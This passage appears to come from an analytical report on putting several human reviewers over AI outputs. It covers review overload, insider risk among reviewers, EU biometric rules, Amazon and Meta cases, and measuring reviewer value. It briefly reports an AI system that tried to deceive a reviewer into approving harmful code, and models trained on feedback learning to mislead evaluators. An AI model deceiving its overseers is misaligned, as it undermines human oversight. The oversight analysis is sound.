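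Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people could oversee it, before the public approved its use. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) also starts from the unreliability of human overseers but puts more hope in better institutions. One of his principles is that overseers should decide collectively. That would help with individual mistakes but not with Green's second problem, that oversight can make a flawed system look respectable. A panel may do this even more than a single official. Naito accepts that review can become a formality but blames the volume of material more than the reviewers.

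### What happened when one firm doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they take effect. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

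The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

Because volume had tripled, people were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, which these percentages don't show. But the number of changes that nobody reviewed had risen roughly ninefold. If volume in the running example grew as much as it did at this company, two reviewers with independent errors would lose their whole advantage once the share of harmful outputs each missed rose from 20% to about 25%.

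Quality at the company does not appear to have dropped suddenly. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, but he and colleagues estimate that the number of reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. Reversals are also a crude measure, since they miss defects that nobody has noticed.

The growth in output does not measure overcompensation, because the added review would have to be a cause of that growth. The company raised its output because it had new tools and an ambitious target, and AI review spread as the extra work arrived. The fall in human review is more suggestive, because people may have reviewed less once an AI was checking too. But overloaded reviewers might have skipped just as many changes without the AI. He and colleagues only describe these trends and do not claim to separate the two explanations.

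Evidence from other organizations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed pull requests at 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the others. The drop in both groups suggests a broader cause than trust or distrust of AI code, such as a lack of time.

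*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of AI agents' pull requests that went unreviewed fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for those written by people. Projects that skipped some reviews seemed to choose which ones by risk, leaving 69% of AI-written tests unreviewed but only 25% of bug fixes. Instead of overcompensating, some organizations evidently tighten their checks as they learn what an AI gets wrong.

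There is good evidence that AI has increased the volume of work faster than people can review it, at least in some organizations, but almost none on whether adding a human reviewer leads an organization to release more. Researchers could test this directly by adding a second reviewer to randomly chosen teams and comparing them with the other teams on how much work they produce and how risky that work is before review.

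### Limiting volume

An organization can decide in advance how much more it will release, without waiting for that test. At a correlation of 0.5, a limit of about 16,700 outputs would keep total harm no higher than it was with one reviewer and 10,000 outputs. To keep half the safety gain, the organization should stop at about 13,300, where 32 harmful outputs would get through. It should base the limit on the miss rate measured for the two reviewers together, because the multiplication rule would allow 50,000 outputs.

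Naito shows that hiring more reviewers delays overload only briefly if the workload keeps compounding. When the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year, each doubling of the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. A limit on submissions restrains the growth itself. In Naito's simulations of rapidly growing fields, such limits kept review workable for longer than extra reviewers did in about 80% of runs, with a median gain of three years. Those figures depend on assumed ranges, not on data from real institutions.

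Naito focuses mainly on patent offices, courts and journals, which receive work from anyone who chooses to submit it. In 2026, for example, the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. A hospital or software company has a simpler task because it controls how much AI output it produces, so overloading its reviewers is largely its own choice.

A limit on the number of outputs can fail if each output gets bigger. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 even without a limit, and engineers who could submit only a fixed number would have had a reason to put more into each one. The organization should therefore also limit how much a reviewer has to read in a day. Riskier uses need a separate limit, because a miss rate measured on appointment reminders is a poor guide to how often the same two people would miss a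 wrong dose.

Most of the outputs that limits hold back would have been sound, so limits are easiest to justify when the AI's extra output is worth little or a single failure does serious damage. An organization can set them without working out whether volume is growing because people feel safer or because AI has made the work cheap.

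## Does each added reviewer add a possible insider?

Limits on volume help when honest reviewers make mistakes. But a reviewer may also be an *insider*, a person with authorized access who misuses it, or whom others bribe, coerce or deceive into misusing it. Reviewers need access to the AI's output, so each one a hospital adds is another person someone could target to get a harmful output released or to see what patients have written.

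If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of being an insider, a group of *n* reviewers has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of including at least one, which is 9.6% for a group of ten. If one insider can do the harm alone, the risk with ten reviewers is nearly ten times the risk with one.

That changes if the harm takes any two of the ten acting together. The chance that the group includes at least two insiders is

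1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ = 0.43%,

where the last term removes the cases with exactly one. This is less than half the 1% risk from a lone reviewer, who needs no partner.

| Reviewers | At least one insider | At least two insiders | At least three insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.01% | – |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.10% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.43% | 0.01% |
| 15 | 14.0% | 0.96% | 0.04% |
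| 20 | 18.2% | 1.69% | 0.10% |

The protection weakens as the group grows, because each new person could pair up with anyone already there. With 16 or more reviewers, the chance that at least two are insiders exceeds the 1% chance that a lone reviewer is one. An organization with that many reviewers could require three people to act together.

The 1% is invented, and the calculation also assumes that no insider recruits a colleague. If a lone insider in a group of ten recruits a partner just over 6% of the time, the risk is back to 1%. Two reviewers who must both approve are much harder to defeat this way, since a lone insider would have to win over the other reviewer half the time to bring the risk back to 1%.

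### Sagan's guards and Bunn's answer

Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites, where an added guard may be a traitor, just as an added engine may catch fire. The worry is reasonable. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. This figure doesn't show that guards are less honest than other employees, because it doesn't account for the share of employees who were guards.

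Bunn had replied in 2004 that a larger force can also deal better with a traitor. A small force may not have enough people for a *two-person rule*, under which nobody is ever alone in a place where one insider could cause a catastrophe. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely work under this rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version.

He also compared what one traitor could do in forces of different sizes. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the fight becomes four against four. With 20 guards, it becomes 19 against four. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, the force of 20 is nearly four times as likely as the force of five to include one, but a single traitor in the larger force makes little difference to the outcome.

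This answer works well for a gunfight, but less well against a guard who unlocks a gate or switches off an alarm beforehand, since 19 loyal colleagues can't help if they don't know an attack has begun. The two-person rule addresses that danger, but only if managers use the extra guards to enforce it.

Bunn accepted that hiring in a hurry could increase the danger. Managers under pressure may do less thorough background checks, and sites competing for the same recruits may lower their standards. Interviews with guards gave some evidence that some American nuclear power plants hired in a hurry after regulators ordered tighter security in response to the September 11 attacks. In the group of ten, a small decline in vetting would remove the advantage over a lone reviewer. If each person's chance of being an insider rises from 1% to 1.6%, the chance of at least two insiders exceeds 1%, the original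 risk with a lone reviewer. Hiring backfired similarly in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, when supervision fell behind.

Sagan has made the same point about secret documents. He told Stanford News in 2017 that 5.1 million Americans, about 1.5% of the population, held security clearances in 2014, and that vetting often becomes less reliable when more people need clearances. He objected to classifying more information after each leak, because doing so increases the number of people who need a clearance. An organization that responds to a bad AI output by adding reviewers should ask how many more people will see confidential material and how well it can vet them.

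### Two people acting together

In a panel transcript from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC, 2017), Sagan says that he and Bunn began collecting insider cases after their exchange over guards made them realize how little good evidence there was. Two of the cases in their guide show how the assumption of independence can fail.

In 1984, the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, received death threats after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. Security officials posted extra guards at her residence, mainly to stop an attack from outside. On October 31, two of her guards killed her. One was her favorite, a longtime bodyguard, and the other was newly added. According to Sagan, they were cousins who had arranged to serve on the same detail.

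If each guard had an independent 1% chance of being an insider, the chance that both were would be one in 10,000. That estimate is unreliable if guards can choose their partners. The case fits Sagan's warning unusually well because the effort to improve security brought in one of the assassins. But Gandhi might still have been killed without the new guard, since the trusted one already had access to her and might have acted alone.

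The other case is a bank robbery in Northern Ireland in 2004. Northern Bank's security required two managers to work together to open the vault. Thieves dressed as policemen went to the homes of two managers, took their families hostage and forced both men to help. They stole £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the two managers of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

If the managers were innocent, no background check could have prevented the robbery. The two-person rule failed because the thieves knew they needed two people and coerced both. An attacker who can coerce one reviewer of AI outputs can probably coerce another, so multiplying the small probabilities that each is coerced would understate the danger. The rule still forced the thieves to hold two families instead of one, which might have stopped a less capable gang.

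Such conspiracies may be more common than security experts believe. Bunn and Sagan report a survey of nuclear security experts in which most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the insider crimes in one database. If one insider in ten found a partner, a group of ten reviewers would have a 1.3% chance of containing two people willing to act together, which is higher than the risk from a lone reviewer. This estimate is rough because the database counts crimes, and many of those insiders may not have needed or looked for a partner.

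### Approving, blocking and reading

A reviewer of AI outputs may have the power to approve an output alone, to block it, or to read the confidential material in it. An insider can misuse any of these powers, and adding a second reviewer affects each risk differently. The table shows the chance that an insider succeeds. As before, each reviewer has a 1% chance of being an insider, and an honest reviewer misses 20% of harmful outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones.

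| What the insider wants | One reviewer | Two, both must approve | Two, one approval suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| To release a particular harmful output | 1% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| To block a particular sound output | 1% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| To read and leak confidential material | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

When both reviewers must approve, an insider who wants to release a harmful output has to get it past an honest colleague. When one approval is enough, the colleague can't stop the release but can usually approve an output that the insider maliciously blocks. The approval rule therefore shifts the risk between harmful releases and wrongful blocks, much as it does with honest mistakes.

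No approval rule reduces the risk of a leak, because an insider who wants to copy a patient's messages only has to open them. Leaks are also harder to notice than blocked replies. Someone waiting for a blocked reply will probably complain, but a patient may never learn that a reviewer sold their messages.

The 0.4% in the table is probably too low, because an insider can choose when and how to act. Bunn saw an example at a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s. The hallway to a vault of weapons-grade material had two radiation detectors in a row, one American and one Russian. Every Thursday, emissions from the building next door set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off that day and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Everyone who worked there knew this, so an insider planning a theft would have known to do it on a Thursday.

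A dishonest reviewer can similarly learn which colleague reads quickly on Friday afternoons and what kinds of output nobody questions. Adding a second reviewer nearly doubles the chance that there is an insider, so two reviewers who must both approve are more dangerous than one unless honest colleagues stop at least half of an insider's attempts. This is true however likely each reviewer is to be an insider, and whether the insider gets past the colleague by good timing, persuasion or a bribe.

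### The helper who took over XZ Utils

In 2024, an attacker came close to planting a back door in software around the world by becoming a trusted helper on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Like many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use, XZ Utils depended on a volunteer maintainer who decided which changes to accept.

According to Black Duck's *What is the Xz Utils Backdoor and what threat does it pose?*, someone using the name Jia Tan created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2021 and gradually became a co-maintainer of XZ Utils. The original maintainer, who cited overwork and burnout, gave up primary oversight of updates. Jia Tan then added a hidden back door. CyberScoop's *Zero trust* reports that a developer found it after noticing unusual performance in a test version, and that people suspect a government was behind Jia Tan.

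The case supports Sagan's warning, since the helper an overworked maintainer accepted was an attacker. But it is little evidence against a rule that two people must approve every change, because the helper largely replaced the original maintainer's oversight instead of adding to it, so the project still depended on one person, who was now the attacker. The person who discovered the back door acted as an extra reviewer, though nobody had appointed him.

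The case doesn't suggest that a lone reviewer is safe, either. Tidelift, which sells services for open-source software, found in a survey that 44% of maintainers work alone and 44% have experienced burnout. Cybersecurity Dive quotes two officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA as saying that the burden of security "shouldn't fall on an individual open source maintainer". The officials want companies that use open-source software to contribute money or their developers' time. A developer on loan from a known employer is easier to vet than a stranger with an online account, though a company can also unknowingly employ an insider.

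Insiders can do harm without intending to. In The Stanford Daily's *Political science professor details increasing danger of ‘insider threats’*, the security researcher Herb Lin distinguishes malicious insiders from people tricked into damaging their own organization. An AI system can also try to deceive a reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a system that tried to deceive a human reviewer into approving harmful code, but the reviewer refused.

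### Separated powers, limited access and logs

Organizations can try to hire only trustworthy people, but Catrantzos argues in *No Dark Corners* (2010) that insiders easily sidestep background checks and that security staff and auditors repeatedly miss them. He would rely more on close teams whose members notice when something is wrong. In one study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had already worried their supervisors or coworkers, but their organizations ignored the signs. That percentage makes insiders look easier to catch than they are, because it leaves out the honest employees who also worried somebody. Close teams can also have the weakness that Gandhi's guards exploited, since friends are more likely to trust one another and may ask to work together.

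An organization can also limit what an insider can do, without knowing who the insider is, by separating powers. If a reviewer edits an output, somebody else should approve the edited version, and reviewers should not choose their partners. If an organization picks two of its ten reviewers at random for each output, two conspirators have only a one in 45 chance of both receiving a particular output. But they will still receive about 222 of every 10,000 outputs together, so random pairing works better when conspirators want to release one of a few sensitive outputs than when they would release almost anything. The organization also has to send a resubmitted output back to the same reviewers, because with a new random pair each time, ten attempts would give the conspirators a 20% chance of receiving it together.

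Limiting access is the main defense against leaks. Suppose again that ten reviewers handle 10,000 outputs, with two people checking each, and that there is a 9.6% chance that the group includes an insider. If all ten can open everything, an average of about 956 outputs will be exposed to an insider. If each person can open only the outputs assigned to them, the average falls to about 199, because each insider can read only a fifth of the material. The average for a lone reviewer is 100. Removing patients' names before review would reduce the damage further, as long as the reviewer doesn't need a name to judge the reply.

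Logs of who opened, changed and approved each output can help find the person responsible for a leak and may deter others, though they won't stop the leak itself. They work badly if insiders can consult them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's own database for his name to find out whether it was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organization's protections against insiders need especially close monitoring. In AI review, reviewers should therefore not have access to the logs of their own activity. The people who examine the logs are possible insiders too, but they pose less risk if the logs leave out the contents of the outputs.

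All these measures take time, and people trying to get their work done may find ways around them. Norman (2004) argues in *With safety and security, more can be less*, a comment on Sagan's article, that the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat security rules that get in their way. They prop open locked doors with wastebaskets and write down passwords that are hard to remember. If every appointment reminder needs two approvals, a busy nurse may borrow a colleague's password to send the messages. The nurse can then give both approvals, and the log will attribute one of them to the colleague. A hospital that requires two approvals only for replies that could do serious harm gives its staff less reason to share passwords.

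## Rules and proposals that put several human reviewers over AI

The European Union's AI Act also reserves double approval for outputs that could do serious harm. *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee every high-risk AI system effectively. Its fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, in which software matches somebody's face or another bodily feature, recorded from a distance, with a person in a database. An organization may act on such a match only after two or more people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, and those people must have the skills, the training and the authority to do so.

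The rule was due to start in August 2026, but a law passed that year, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to December 2, 2027. There are no results yet, so the rule can only be judged by its design.

Either verifier can stop the organization from acting, so this is an all-must-approve rule. It guards against acting on a match to the wrong person, which the preamble to the EU AI Act treats as serious enough to justify extra oversight. Recital 73 of the preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website, also makes the rule fairly easy to meet. The two people may work for the same organization, and one of them may be operating the system. The recital adds that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically.

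Suppose the software returns 1,000 matches, 100 of them to the wrong person, and each verifier wrongly confirms 20% of those 100. One verifier would let 20 mistaken identities through. Two would let 4 through if their errors were independent, and 12 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The true figure is probably closer to 12, because the software picks out faces that look alike, and a close lookalike can fool both verifiers. If the operator counts as one of the two verifiers and confirms every match, only the other person is checking, and 20 get through.

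The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. According to the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, two people need not verify a match in these fields if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The exception is not automatic, but it gives a government that does not want the second check a way to remove it.

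A second verifier from another organization would be less likely to share the first verifier's habits, but would also give a second organization access to biometric data. The rule could also encourage riskier use. An agency that knows two people will check every match might set its software to report weaker matches. This possibility is a reason for caution, though it isn't a finding about how agencies behave.

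The safest prediction about this rule, based on the structural view, is that organizations will act on fewer wrong matches and reject more correct ones. The size of the gain depends on how organizations interpret "separately." They could hide the first verifier's verdict from the second, and they could also ask each verifier to pick the person out of several similar faces without saying which one the software chose.

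### Who answers for a wrong match

Article 14(5) puts the duty on the organizations that build and use the system, and does not specify how the two verifiers should share the blame for a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues worry that the human overseer may become a scapegoat for everyone else. They cite a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving car that Uber was testing. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before it. The driver, who was looking down and had allegedly been watching a phone, bore criminal and civil liability, and Uber bore none.

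Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could borrow from British asbestos cases when a long exchange between a person and a machine leads to harm and it is hard to say whose input caused it. In those cases, several employers had exposed workers who later developed cancer, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease. The courts made each employer pay in proportion to its share of the exposure.

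Responsibility is easier to assign when two verifiers both confirm a wrong match. Each one's mistake is on record, and either could have prevented the harm by objecting. Each can therefore answer for their own verification instead of sharing the blame, provided the organization gave them enough time and information to check the match properly.

### Senior sign-off at Amazon

Amazon required two reviews in March 2026, though no comparable law led it to do so. Some reports also claimed that the company had singled out AI-assisted code. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, relays a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to have senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes that requirement as already in force. Amazon denied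 introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

Internal documents suggest that managers were at least worried about AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes two versions of a briefing that the Financial Times saw. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. According to CNBC, Treadwell also wrote that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

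The accounts are mostly compatible. The 90-day reset covered changes to certain critical systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI, so Amazon could have required two reviews for those systems without any rule about AI. The denial in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* is also narrower than the one on the company's website. It rules out senior sign-off on *every* AI-assisted change, but Amazon could still have required it for some. The reports therefore support a temporary tightening of review for Amazon's most important systems, but they don't confirm a general sign-off rule for AI-assisted code.

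The outages give reason to doubt that Amazon mainly lacked a second reviewer. NDTV reports that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in the March 2 outage and 6.3 million in the March 5 outage. The larger outage followed a change that somebody had deployed without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Requiring a second approval does not stop changes that skip the approval process. The reset also required engineers to use an internal approval tool and an automated check, and these may have mattered more than the extra reviewer.

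In the one incident that Amazon says involved an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who knew the system well might have noticed that the advice was old, but one who checked it against the same wiki would have wrongly confirmed it. Amazon also says that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. Limiting how much of the website one change can affect would have reduced the damage even if every reviewer had missed the mistake.

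Senior sign-off would create little new insider risk, because senior engineers usually have access to the code already. It is more likely to affect how carefully the junior engineer checks the AI's work, since a colleague with more authority will answer for the result. Senior engineers' time is also scarce. According to Roytburg, Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and those cut in the first round were mostly middle managers.

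The 90 days would have ended around June 2026, but Amazon does not appear to have published figures comparing outages before and after. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that by November the company had revised its guidelines for engineers to emphasize results for customers over how much AI they use. If the earlier emphasis on using AI had led engineers to accept its suggestions too readily, the revision could make the first check more careful, but it does not show whether the second check worked.

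### The argument that stacked approvals make AI less safe

*The N-Tier Confirmation Cascade*, a 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, argues that responses like Amazon's backfire. In its scenario, a company adds a human reviewer after an AI makes an embarrassing mistake. Three months later, the reviewers handle 500 outputs a day, spend 12 seconds on each and approve 97%. After another incident, the company adds a senior reviewer, and the process ends up with three tiers and four times the original cost.

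The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Reading 500 outputs at 12 seconds each takes 100 minutes, so one full-time reviewer could spend four times as long on each. Something other than volume must be making these reviewers hurry. The 97% approval rate also doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% in the running example, where 2% of outputs are harmful.

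The post presents the scenario as typical but does not say that it comes from a real company. It also reports that in "one industry survey", which it does not name, 68% of teams had no clear guidelines on what reviewers should check and 42% of reviewers had no formal training. The post ends with a list of links but does not connect them to particular claims, so it is hard to tell which claims are based on research.

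The scenario does describe one real design fault. The senior reviewer sees only the outputs that the first reviewer flagged, so confident mistakes that the first reviewer approved go straight out. This appeals stage can only add to false approvals unless the first reviewer starts flagging more. The post's criticism is right for this arrangement but does not apply to a second reviewer who checks what the first has approved.

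Its most original point is that if tired reviewers approve confident answers without checking them, training an AI on those approvals teaches it to sound confident. Wen and colleagues (2024) similarly found, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that a model's wrong answers persuaded human evaluators more often after it was trained on human feedback. But that study did not vary the number of reviewers, so it cannot show that a second approval makes the problem worse. A company can also avoid this danger by not using routine approvals as training data.

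The post recommends approving an output automatically when the AI is confident, sending doubtful ones to people, and checking a random 5 to 10% of the automatic approvals. The company could use the sample to estimate how often the AI is confidently wrong. Checking the sample would stop only about 5 to 10% of the harmful outputs among the automatic approvals, even if reviewers never missed one. The plan is therefore best suited to outputs that a company can correct after release.

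### Human checkpoints in AI-assisted research

There is better evidence that people with the power to stop an AI can reduce failures. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a system in which AI agents carry out a social science study, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. A person had to approve the choice of question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish.

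In the main experiment, 72 of 100 studies had a critical failure when the AI ran everything, compared with 16 of 100 in the version with human checkpoints. Typical failures were invented references, questions that the data could not answer and conclusions that did not match the results. But the version with checkpoints also used fixed code to prepare and analyze the data, whereas the AI wrote its own code when it ran everything.

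A smaller experiment separated the two changes, with 20 studies in each group. The table shows the share that failed.

| How the system handled data | No human checkpoints | Human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the code | 70% | 45% |
| Fixed code | 35% | 20% |

The checkpoints appear to help in both rows, though by much less than the headline result suggests. With fixed code, the difference between 35% and 20% is only three studies. Across both rows, 21 of 40 studies failed without checkpoints and 13 of 40 failed with them. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the checkpoints had no effect.

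The experiment's way of counting failures also favors the checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues counted it as a success when the person in charge refused to approve a flawed study. That makes sense when the aim is to stop bad research from getting out, but someone who refused everything would have had a perfect score. In the main experiment, expert judges did not find the method credible in 35 of the 100 studies from the version with checkpoints, yet only 16 counted as failures. Refusals probably explain much of that gap. The judges did not know which version had produced a study, though a record that ended in a human refusal would have revealed the version.

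One case shows how the checkpoints worked. The AI proposed comparing rural and urban residents to measure whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation. This comparison is fair only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began. The question seemed sensible and passed the first checkpoint. A statistical test then showed that the trends had differed, but the AI played this down in its early drafts and treated it as fixable. The problem remained, and the person in charge refused to approve the study at the final checkpoint.

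A second reviewer at the first checkpoint would have been little use, because the test result did not exist yet. The three checkpoints resemble Landau's overlap, in that people at each later checkpoint could catch problems that were not visible at an earlier one. The results therefore support giving people the power to block at several stages, but they do not show whether adding a second person at the same stage would help. Zhu and colleagues also did not measure how long the people at the checkpoints spent or how carefully they read.

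The full system's advantage was largest for studies using population registers from China's Qing dynasty, where the failure rate was 88% without its safeguards and 16% with them. It was smallest for a modern survey of older people, where the failure rate was 64% without the safeguards and 20% with them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the AI is weakest on data that rarely appeared in its training, but they measured familiarity only roughly, by counting the medical publications that mention each dataset. If they are right, an organization should assign reviewers to the tasks least familiar to the AI, as well as to those where a mistake would do the most harm.

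### Removing posts at Meta

Meta has used extra reviewers to stop its systems from removing too many posts. For years, under a program called cross-check, Facebook and Instagram gave posts by politicians, celebrities and business partners additional review before removing them. When the ordinary process found that a post broke the rules, it came down if it was by an ordinary user, but stayed up until more people had looked at it if the user was on a cross-check list.

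The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, published its findings on the cross-check program in December 2022. Meta told the board that decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average. Posts that Meta had already identified as breaking its rules therefore stayed up while they were spreading fastest. The board concluded that the program served Meta's business interests more directly than its stated commitment to human rights. It also found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

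The delay did so much damage because posts stayed up during it. The EU's rule on face matches also forbids an organization to act while it waits for the second verifier, but that protects the person from a mistake. Under cross-check, waiting to act protected the person who posted and left everyone else exposed to the post. An organization that adds a reviewer therefore has to decide both how to combine the verdicts and what happens to an output before the last verdict arrives.

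In January 2025, Meta extended a similar idea to more of its users, announcing that more removals would need several reviewers to agree. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. The company had also begun using AI language models for a second opinion.

If the automated system's output is a decision to remove a post, this is an all-must-approve rule. A false approval then removes a harmless post, and a false rejection leaves a harmful one up. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 removals and 150 are mistakes, a 15% rate that is in the middle of Meta's range. Suppose also that the reviewers have the same error rates as in the running example.

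| Reviewers who must agree to a removal | Harmless posts removed, out of 150 | Rule-breaking posts left up, out of 850 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 43 |
| Two, independent errors | 6 | 83 |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 18 | 63 |

In its report on the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. It also reported that violent and graphic content on Facebook had risen from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%.

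The structural view would predict this pattern, but the multiple-reviewer rule may have had little to do with it. Meta had also stopped looking automatically for many less serious violations, relaxed some of its rules and raised the confidence its systems needed before removing anything. Each of those changes would reduce mistaken removals and leave more harmful posts up. Meta also attributed part of the rise to people sharing more such content. To isolate the effect of the extra reviewers, Meta would have to compare similar posts that needed different numbers of them.

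All the reviewers see the same post and apply the same written policy, so an unclear policy can mislead them all. The rule makes it harder for one bribed or biased reviewer to take down a critic's post, but it also lets a single reviewer keep a harmful post up. Meta answers for the result in public, while the user who complained may never learn who disagreed.

### Three lines of defense

AI companies can also add layers above the people who check outputs. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed that developers adopt a model common in banking. The first line is the research and product teams, who create the risks and must manage them. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise those teams and challenge their decisions. The third is internal auditors, who are independent of management and tell the board of directors whether the first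 two lines are working.

Schuett argues that having three lines would help a company find risks that no team is handling and would give the board better information. There is a real danger that two teams will each assume the other is covering a risk, and clear roles should help with this. These benefits come more from organization than from redundancy. The multiplication rule does not apply to the three lines, because the auditors do not examine every decision and can usually only report a problem, not stop a release. The second line can stop a release only if the company has given it a veto.

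The lines may also share more information than their names suggest. Risk specialists usually learn about a system from the team that built it, and auditors read the records both groups kept. If the builders miss a danger or leave it out, everyone above them may approve the same incomplete account. NASA had this weakness before *Challenger*, when four levels of approval could depend on one examination.

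Banks' experience with the three lines of defence model gives reason for caution. After the 2008 financial crisis and a series of scandals, the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had blurred and that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. This is close to what Sagan feared, with shirking and false confidence in the same institutions. But the commission was explaining failures after the fact, and it had no comparison with similar banks that lacked the three lines, which might have done worse.

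Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, found that the second line often lacked independence and expertise, and that people in the first line had incentives to take risks. They proposed making external auditors and bank supervisors a formal fourth line. Outsiders depend less on the managers they review, but adding them does not change the first line's incentives. If researchers earn praise for releasing an AI model early, changing what they earn praise for may achieve more than adding another audit.

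In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it.

A board committee could matter most, because a board has authority over the managers who decide on a release. The accord gives the auditor no legal power to block a release, so an auditor's warning works only if the committee acts on it or the public hears of it. Auditors would also need deep access to a company's systems to find anything its own staff had missed, which makes each auditor a possible insider threat. If the six companies all hired the same audit firm, one mistaken method could leave the same danger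 undetected at all six.

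## How to measure whether another reviewer helps

An organization can find out whether an extra reviewer helps its own process by measuring the reviewer's *net contribution*. This is the number of harmful outputs they stop that would otherwise have passed, minus any that the first reviewer now misses because a second exists. It equals the fall in the number of harmful outputs that get through.

Managers are more likely to count the second reviewer's catches, which are easy to see, but this count overstates the gain. In the running example, suppose the second reviewer checks every output the first approves and stops 60% of the harmful ones.

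| | Missed by the first reviewer | Caught by the second | Harmful outputs that pass | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | – | 40 | – |
| Two, first as careful as before | 40 | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| Two, first somewhat less careful | 60 | 36 | 24 | 16 |
| Two, first much less careful | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

The second reviewer catches the most in the last row, where the organization gains nothing. Counting catches is even more misleading if the second reviewer also reads outputs that the first rejected, because the first had already stopped most of what the second catches. The organization should make the same comparison for sound outputs to see how many more it now blocks.

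Once a second reviewer has started work, nobody can observe how much the first would have missed alone, so that number has to come from earlier measurements or from similar reviewers who still work alone.

### Planting known errors

Planted errors, which give people a reason to look in Rahman's scheme, can also measure how much reviewers miss. A test could run as follows:

1. Collect outputs that experts agree are harmful, and some that they agree are sound.
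2. Mix them into the ordinary queue, for people working alone and for pairs.
3. Record each person's decision separately.
4. Remove the harmful plants before they reach anyone.
5. Compare the share of harmful plants that got past one person with the share that got past two.

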